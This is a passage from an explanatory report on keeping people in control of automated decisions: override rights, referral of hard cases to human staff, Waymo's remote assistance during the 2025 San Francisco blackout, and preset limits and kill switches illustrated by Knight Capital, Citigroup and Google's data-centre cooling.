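Over the same 20 days, the ten dispatchers together make 1,000 traffic overrides, enough to estimate the average effect of a traffic override with a standard error of about $0.95. The company can therefore set override rights by type of case after a month, but it needs most of a year to set them by dispatcher.

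In the meantime, it can combine a person's record with the group's average, a method statisticians call shrinkage. In the example, dispatchers' true skill varies with a standard deviation of $3, the same as the standard error after 20 days, so the individual record and the group average deserve equal weight. If a dispatcher's measured gain is $4 and the group's average is a loss of $2, the best estimate is a gain of $1.

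Angelova and colleagues also considered their estimates for single judges generally too imprecise to rank each one reliably. But when they split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the earlier results predicted the later ones. A judge whose estimate was 1 percentage point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second. Differences in skill are therefore real and fairly lasting, but a court that withdrew override rights from particular judges after a few hundred cases would make mistakes.

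### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a dispatcher moves an order from one courier to another, the company sees how the second courier did, but not how the first would have. Comparing these orders with the rest is misleading, because dispatchers step in when they expect trouble. If 20% of the orders they move arrive late and only 5% of the others do, the dispatchers may still have done well, since perhaps 40% of the moved orders would have been late without them.

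Randomly holding back some overrides, as Zalando did, shows what would have happened without them. But a court can't release defendants at random against a judge's decision, so nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have missed their trial. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all have behaved badly.

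The researchers narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, which let the researchers observe how such defendants behaved and extrapolate to judges who released fewer. Even when they extrapolated less and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

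The delivery company could use the same method if it assigned orders to dispatchers at random and some of them hardly ever intervened. Otherwise it would need to block some overrides, which is sometimes a bad idea. If a packer says that a load is too heavy for a bicycle, sending it anyway to see what happens could injure the courier. When an override makes a decision safer and costs little, the company should grant the right to make it without waiting for proof.

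A dispatcher who loses the right to override also loses the chance to show that they have improved, so the company would have to let some of their proposed changes through. The company should retest useful overrides whenever the program changes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list several cases in which researchers learned why people departed from an algorithm and then improved it. Once the program receives live packing times, for example, packers' delays may add nothing.

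People may also behave differently once they know that their right to override the system depends on their results. Zalando's managers didn't know that the company was blocking their discounts. Dispatchers who know their overrides can be blocked might propose only safe, minor changes, or stop reporting problems because they expect to be ignored. Their employer could reduce this risk by telling them why it refused an override, and by continuing to record their reasons even when it doesn't act on them.

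Finally, measurements from ordinary weeks are a poor guide to how useful overrides will be when the program breaks down. The eight dispatchers who lose money by overriding a working program might save a lot if it suddenly misread every address, as long as they could see the correct ones. The company could restore everyone's override rights whenever late deliveries or refunds rise well above normal.

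## Referring hard cases to a person

A person who overrides a system has to find the bad decisions among thousands of good ones. With referral, the system sends the cases where its confidence is lowest to a person, who decides them. This works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and someone is available to respond.

### The referral rule

A system should refer a case when:

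> expected loss if the system decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of the person's time and of waiting

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a simple rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. The machine calculates how likely each possible answer is, and either accepts the most likely one or rejects the case. If a right answer costs nothing, the machine should reject a case whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. For example, if a misread cheque costs a bank $5 and a clerk can read it for $0.10, the machine should reject every cheque on which it has more than a 2% chance of error.

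Chow also described how errors fall as the machine rejects more cases. The machine rejects the most doubtful cases first, which removes many errors. Once the bank's machine reaches its 2% threshold, rejecting another 100 cases removes only about two errors.

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, no matter who handles the case. But people find some cases harder than others. Suppose the delivery company's program gets 30% of orders to new buildings wrong, while dispatchers would get 35% wrong. For orders with unusual loads, the program gets 10% wrong and dispatchers would get 1% wrong. A rule based only on how likely the program is to be wrong would refer the orders to new buildings first, which would make those decisions worse.

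"Learning to defer" deals with this by training the model on the person's record as well as its own. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced the term. Each training case contains the facts, the right answer and the answer that a person gave. Training penalises the model for its own errors when it answers a case, and for the person's errors plus the use of their time when it refers one. The model therefore learns to refer the unusual loads and handle the new buildings itself. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train the answering and the referring together so that, with enough data, the division of cases approaches the best possible one.

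The method needs records of how people decide every type of case, including those the company normally automates. It also assumes that people will keep deciding as well as they did in those records. A new dispatcher, or an experienced one at the end of a long shift, may do worse. In its basic form, the method also applies the same penalty to every referral, however many others are waiting.

### Referral at the delivery company

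Reviewing all 10,000 daily assignments would lose the company $780 a day, by the gain formula. Suppose instead that the program flags 500 assignments and that these contain half of the day's 200 errors. With the same dispatchers, who correct 60% of errors and spoil 1% of good assignments, the daily result is:

| Effect of reviewing the 500 flagged assignments | Value a day |
|---|---|
| 60 errors corrected | +$600 |
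| 4 good assignments spoilt | −$40 |
| 500 reviews at $0.10 | −$50 |
| Gain | +$510 |

The company would lose $1,290 by reviewing the other 9,500 assignments, because only about 1% of them are wrong. Reviewing the flagged assignments would still gain $60 a day if the dispatchers did worse than expected and caught only 15% of the errors. The catch rate might rise, because errors would be less rare among the assignments they review.

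The program should refer an assignment to a dispatcher only if the assignment's chance of being wrong is above the break-even rate of 3.3%, even when dispatchers have time to review more. If the next 500 most doubtful assignments contained only ten errors, reviewing them would lose the company $39.

That figure leaves out waiting time. If an idle courier adds $0.50 to the cost of each referred order, the threshold rises to 11.5%. The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the dispatchers are, and a program that refers orders equally often on a quiet Monday and in a storm will refer too many or too few on at least one of those days.

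### When the system is confidently wrong

Even with good flags, the company suffers the 100 errors the program didn't flag. The rule compares estimated losses, so a case the program wrongly rates as safe never reaches a dispatcher.

The fault that causes an error can also stop the program from referring the case to a person. If the program reads every order's weight as zero, it treats all 30 of the day's overloaded bicycles as easy trips and refers none of them. Learning to defer helps only if the training data contain similar mistakes, so it can't prepare the model for situations that are new to both the model and its trainers.

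Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, may have had this problem on American freeways in autumn 2026. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), 11 of its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating area to reduce the cars' exposure to such closures. The cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, which roadworks can suddenly make wrong. It isn't clear whether any of the 11 requested help first, but if none did, more remote staff would have made no difference.

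California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had also failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

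Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another case, in which a police car weaved across all the lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind it, and a Waymo car tried to drive past. A person who had never seen this manoeuvre would probably have been puzzled and held back, but the software doesn't always drive more cautiously in a new situation.

A company can reduce the danger by requiring a referral in certain circumstances, however confident the system is. It can also let other people refer cases, as packers at the delivery company could when a load is too heavy.

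### Staffing as a queue

Referral also fails if nobody answers in time. In an invented example, a company runs 3,000 driverless vehicles that each request help once an hour on average, or 50 requests a minute in total. If each answer takes an agent one minute, 50 of the 70 agents on duty are busy on average.

This looks ample. If the vehicles' requests are independent, a standard queueing formula shows that only about one request in 200 has to wait.

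Now suppose that requests double to 100 a minute. The agents can answer only 70, so the queue grows by 30 vehicles a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 vehicles are waiting, and one at the back will wait almost nine minutes. If requests then return to normal, the queue shrinks by only 20 vehicles a minute and takes another half an hour to clear.

The example assumes that requests keep arriving at 100 a minute. In reality, a waiting vehicle may send no new requests, which would slow the queue's growth. But it may also block the vehicles behind it, which may then need help too.

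Adding staff is expensive. At $24 an hour, keeping 120 agents on duty day and night instead of 70 would cost about $10.5 million more a year, and even 120 would be too few if requests tripled.

The harm also depends on what a vehicle does while it waits for an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that a truck that gets no answer will do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Many trucks waiting this way would delay freight, but they would not block city traffic as cars stopped at junctions do.

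### What Waymo's remote agents do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that on 17 February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The vehicles were providing more than 400,000 rides a week.

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, these agents respond to requests from cars rather than monitoring particular cars or looking for trouble. When a car's software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the suggestion, and it controls the steering and brakes throughout. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent is then available to other cars.

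Waymo's specialised team in the United States handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. It also has a tool that can prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though as of February Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla's agents can go further and take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, according to the company's letter to Markey.

Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. In those cases, the car continues without the agent, so the agent is not a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. But when a car requests confirmation before crossing a junction, it waits for the answer, so the agent is a gate. The total number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much the fleet relies on its agents, which depends on how many requests make a car wait and for how long.

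Outsiders can't calculate how often remote agents help self-driving vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none of the seven companies it covered would disclose this. Waymo told Markey that such figures were trade secrets.

The report also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where a message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between car and agent, compared with 150 for its American centres. The extra tenth of a second would matter if the agents were driving, but it matters much less when an answer takes several seconds.

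Human agents can also give wrong answers. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The software was supposed to reject unsafe advice, but didn't. So the referral rule has to include the expected loss if the person decides, as well as if the system does.

### The San Francisco blackout

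On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car also sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion.

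Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The city's account comes from two sources. One is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the emergency services. The other is the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes.

| Time | What happened |
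|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to call some cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| After 5:14 pm | A stopped Waymo car blocks an ambulance on its way to a call, which arrives 40 minutes late |
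| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

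Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the cars were stuck in traffic rather than stopped at dark signals. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops rather than cars.

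The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true numbers were much higher, because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports.

### Where the bottleneck was

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile links between the cars and the agents. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives the same explanation and also reports Waymo's testimony that its system was overwhelmed. Waymo's filing mentions only the surge in requests. Both could have happened, but the surge fits the timing better, since answers slowed down only after five hours.

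The requests probably bunched together or took much longer than a minute to answer, or too few agents were free or certified to answer them. The average load was probably not the problem. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings between noon and 5:55 pm, that would be about 20 a minute, which about 20 agents could have handled even if every crossing had required a one-minute answer.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests a further cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published on a Stanford University site. He argues that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. Some of the stopped cars were blocking each other, so an agent might have to free a particular car before the others could move. A company that treats each car as a separate case can easily miss this.

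Sorting the requests in the invented queue could greatly shorten the wait for an urgent one. With 600 vehicles waiting and 70 agents who each take a minute per request, a new request waits almost nine minutes if agents answer in order of arrival. But an agent becomes free about every second, so if the company knew that a vehicle was blocking an ambulance, it could move that request to the front of the queue and answer it almost immediately.

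The car may not detect this, so Waymo runs a telephone line for emergency services. During the blackout, that line also had a queue. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling 40% more emergency calls than usual.

Waymo had some warning. During another emergency, on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

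### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there make fewer requests about dark signals. Under the referral rule, the cars should have been referring fewer cases because waiting had become more harmful. Waymo's staff also receive an alert when such requests suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing urgent problems, according to SFCTA.

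These changes address the right problem, because one person can confirm that a district has lost power instead of hundreds of cars each requesting confirmation. But the cars now handle more crossings without human help, so their software has to make good decisions at dark signals. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although Waymo doesn't say how many were made without help. The new arrangement is also specific to blackouts, and a flood or an earthquake would present different problems.

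Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it had for each car, or when it could respond faster.

### The critics

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo took almost an hour to do so after the requests surged. In the invented queue, suspending service after five minutes would have left 150 vehicles waiting, instead of the 600 waiting after 20 minutes. But stopping a service takes time, because cars with passengers still have to finish their trips or find somewhere to park.

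Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help with a moderate surge, but a company would still need a plan for when they were all busy.

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew the opposite conclusion. Riggs told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that less human involvement would make them safer. That may be true at dark signals, where the cars mostly drove correctly, but it is less convincing for closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, where the cars later did the wrong thing.

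Tesla (2026) told the state regulator that its own cars completed every ride during the blackout. Tesla is a competitor, and those cars used driver-assistance software with a person in the driver's seat. The comparison still shows an advantage of having one person per car, because each driver had to deal with only one dark signal at a time, however many other cars were in the same position. But the company has to pay a driver for every car, which is the expense driverless taxis are meant to avoid.

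### What regulators have done since

State regulators said soon after the blackout that they were looking into it, but there seems to be no official finding on why the requests overwhelmed Waymo. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. The staff then approved its expansion into more of California (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

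San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. The staff ruled this outside the scope of their review because the motor vehicle department is responsible for road safety. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal for new rules, covers administrative matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, but not mass stoppages.

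San Francisco had asked the state to go further and make companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies, and disclose where their cars stop and for how long. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet. A city could then judge a company's preparations before an earthquake.

Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency crews.

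### A team that screens alerts

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns when a patient may be getting worse. If every warning goes straight to the ward, nurses have to interrupt their work for many false alarms and may start to ignore the warnings. Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare organisation, put another team between the software and the ward.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated this arrangement. A program used electronic records to identify patients at high risk of deteriorating. Its alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely, who reviewed the records and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team when a patient needed attention. Bedside staff therefore received a nurse's assessment instead of every automatic alert.

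Kaiser Permanente introduced the system at 19 hospitals in northern California at different times between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the system was running with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the system was in use, when no alerts were sent. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

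The benefit is large and comes from real wards, but the hospitals did not assign patients at random, and care may have improved over those years for other reasons. The study also had no group of hospitals where alerts went directly to the ward, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the remote nurses.

A screening team makes most sense when checking an alert takes much less time than acting on it. In a hypothetical example, a remote nurse spends five minutes on each of 100 alerts and passes 20 on to a ward team, which spends 30 minutes on each. Together they spend a little over 18 hours, compared with 50 if the ward team investigated every alert. The saving is worthwhile only if the remote nurse rarely dismisses a patient who is in danger.

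Waymo's hotline could have used someone to separate calls about blocked ambulances from less urgent ones. But a screening team also has a queue, and can become the new bottleneck if alerts surge.

### Requests that arrive together

Companies usually plan staffing from the average number of requests for help plus a margin for random variation. That works for hospital patients, who mostly deteriorate for separate reasons, and for cars that meet separate obstacles. But the same situations tend to be ambiguous to all cars that run the same software, so if an event such as a blackout makes one car request help, it will probably make every other car it affects do the same. A larger fleet doesn't smooth out the surge, because the same event affects more cars.

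A company should therefore estimate the load its staff would face in the worst event it can reasonably expect, and decide beforehand how to reduce that load. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary. This can prevent a queue, as long as the company acts early and the cars already on the road can find somewhere safe to stop.

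The delivery company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. On a normal day, one dispatcher can easily review the 50 orders referred each hour. If a storm makes half of its 1,000 hourly assignments uncertain, the program will refer 500. The dispatcher can review 240 an hour, so after an hour 260 orders will be waiting, and the last of them will wait another 65 minutes.

Most of the 500 referrals depend on whether people can still cycle in that district, so the program should group those referrals and show the dispatcher that question once. Two more dispatchers could also keep up, if the company could find them in time.

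## Setting limits in advance and stopping the system

A limit set in advance applies to every decision, however many arrive at once, and software enforces it at its own speed without needing anyone on duty. People exercise their judgement beforehand, when they have time to think, but they have to foresee what could go wrong.

### What people can decide beforehand

The most basic choice is the system's objective. If the delivery company tells its program to minimise courier costs, customers in distant streets will wait a long time. If it tells the program to minimise lateness, it will pay for too many couriers. The company can balance the two by putting a price on each, but no formula covers everything that matters, so it also needs limits and conditions for stopping the program. The examples below are invented.

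| Type | Example | What happens when the program reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single action | No load over 12 kg on a bicycle | The program must choose another vehicle |
| Limit on the rate of change | The delivery fee rises by at most $1 in ten minutes | The rest of the rise waits |
| Limit on a total | At most $1,000 of automatic refunds an hour | Staff handle further refunds |
| Halt condition | A tenth of couriers report a wrong address within ten minutes | The program stops assigning orders |

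Each type catches errors that the others miss. A faulty program that pays out thousands of $5 refunds never exceeds a limit of $20 per refund, but it reaches the hourly limit after 200 refunds. The halt condition works even if nobody foresaw the fault, because it depends on the fault's consequences, not its cause.

Limits also differ in whether the person on duty can override them. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, explains the distinction in its *Final Notice* (2024) on the American bank Citigroup. A soft limit produces a warning that a trader can override. A hard limit stops the trade, and no individual trader can override it. Managers can change a hard limit, but only separately from the trade.

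With a soft limit, a person has to approve the exceptions and may click through the warnings out of habit. A hard limit avoids this but blocks the occasional action that breaks the limit for a good reason. A company can sometimes make a limit hard for the program and soft for people, as Zalando did with its limits on price changes.

### Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital had limits, but it hadn't connected them to the program that sent its orders, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

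Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The old code on that server included a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that the function used to determine when an order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on.

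From about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began to send orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

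Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. Knight also capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including these 212.

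If the unwanted positions grew evenly, Knight added about $2.5 million to them every second. The table shows estimates of when different hard limits would have stopped the router, and how much Knight would have lost if the loss had stayed at 7% of the position.

| Limit that stops the router automatically | Time until it acts | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares traded for a customer may not exceed the customer's order | Almost none | Almost none |
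| $2 million in the account | 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million of unexplained positions across the firm | 40 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion of unexplained positions across the firm | 7 minutes | $70 million |

The real losses would probably have been smaller, because Knight's own trading helped move prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%.

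Even the billion-dollar limit would have saved Knight about $390 million, so a crude limit can be very valuable. The $2 million limit may have been too low a threshold for halting the whole firm, because the account also held other temporary positions and Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight could have used the $2 million limit to trigger an alarm and set a higher limit for an automatic halt.

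### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup's London trading business had hard limits that blocked orders automatically, but they left a gap. On 2 May 2022 a trader there wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

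The trader looked at one field to confirm the size. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the units by a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible. According to the PRA, 65 of them came from hard limits. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, but without market data the warning for that limit didn't show the total. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

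| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | | $58 million |
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | | $1.4 billion |

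Citigroup sold so little of the basket partly because its trading algorithm spread the orders over the day, which worked like a limit on the rate of trading. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders after 14 minutes. An index of European shares had already fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the incident. The limit must also reject any basket whose value the software can't calculate, or missing data could disable it just when the trader's own check has failed.

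London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket. This was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which was about $166,000, so the limit was too high to catch a small slip. Citigroup later cut it to $250 million. Even then, 349 orders just below the limit could add up to $87 billion, so a bank also needs a limit on the total. The $4 billion limit on the total would still allow a basket almost 70 times as large as the one the trader intended. The desk needs room for large legitimate orders, so it depends on soft warnings to catch smaller mistakes.

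### What trading rules require

Knight's failure happened after the US market access rule took effect in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight had reviewed its controls mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk accidentally used test data in live trading, and it responded by fixing that desk's system. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule.

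European rules also expressly require a kill switch. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, the British version requires firms to be able to withdraw all unexecuted orders immediately. Firms must also test their algorithms under extreme market conditions. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, so if Knight had used one after 20 minutes, it would still have had about $3 billion of unwanted positions.

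Involving a person doesn't by itself exempt a firm from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the EU markets regulator ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any feature of the order other than where to send it, even when people intervene.

Supervisors now complain more about how firms manage limits than about missing limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms it covered had adequate limits on orders before they reached the market. But some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for these limits, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) confirms that the FCA asked two firms for formal attestations. The review relied heavily on the firms'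 own assessments and documents, so it may have missed limits that look adequate on paper but would fail in practice, as Knight's did.

FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, found that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit limits and had not documented why they considered them reasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that firms should document any changes they make to limits during the day.

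ESMA (2026) published guidance in February because national supervisors had been applying the EU rules, including those on limits, differently. The guidance drew on a 2024 review of firms' controls. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes that review as a response to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, where Citigroup executed some of its mistaken orders.

### Google's data-centre cooling

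Limits can also allow a company to remove an approver. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators checked and carried out its recommendations. The operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get similar savings without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the replacement system, which controls the cooling directly.

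Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards actions it has low confidence in, checks the best remaining action against limits that the operators have set, and sends it to the data centre. A separate local control system then checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a safety limit anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also switch to the older rule-based controls at any time.

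Google kept the system within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%.

That figure compares the system with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may explain part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often operators took back control or the automatic fallback acted. The case shows that limits made a company with a lot to lose willing to stop approving each action, but it gives little evidence of how well each safeguard worked.

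### Putting limits into words

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later tested the savings more carefully and showed how hard it is to write the limits. Working with the equipment company Trane, they applied a similar method to a university and a commercial building. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's usual rule-based controller. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept conditions within the limits about as reliably as Trane's controller.

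The program had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the results, such as water temperatures. Software can guarantee the first kind by refusing any forbidden setting. It can only predict whether an action will break the second kind. Luo and colleagues therefore used several neural networks and treated disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The program considered an action only if:

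> predicted result + safety factor × uncertainty ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 8°C. The networks predict 7.8°C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. With a safety factor of 2, the program adds two standard deviations to the average and gets 8.2°C, so it rejects the action, although the water would probably have stayed within the limit. A larger safety factor prevents more violations but also rules out more useful actions.

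Building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they struggled to list every limit in advance, having never needed to state them so precisely. Some of their limits conflicted, which left the program with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues had to work through these problems with Trane and the managers, so the people who set limits need time to revise them after the system starts running.

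Evidence from wider use is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the Trane work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report of 14–21% savings from AI control in a working data centre. But Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures aren't always comparable and may not reflect what operators would save at their own sites.

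A designer can enforce a temperature limit by penalising a program during training for letting equipment overheat, or by correcting its unsafe actions before they take effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes work in which correction led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did. The corrected program had also learned by imitation first, so correction may not account for the whole difference.

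*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that only 31% of operators surveyed would let a well-trained AI system adjust data-centre equipment settings, such as cooling temperatures, within preset ranges, down from 35% in 2025. By comparison, 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms.

### Choosing and revising the level

A tighter limit reduces the damage done before the system stops but causes more needless halts. Suppose the delivery company's program pays refunds automatically and halts when it reaches an hourly limit. Twice a year, a fault makes it pay out the full hourly limit before it halts. Each needless halt costs $300 in staff time.

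| Hourly limit on refunds | Needless halts a year | Cost of needless halts | Money lost to faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 40 | $12,000 | $1,000 | $13,000 |
| $1,000 | 4 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $3,200 |
| $10,000 | 0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

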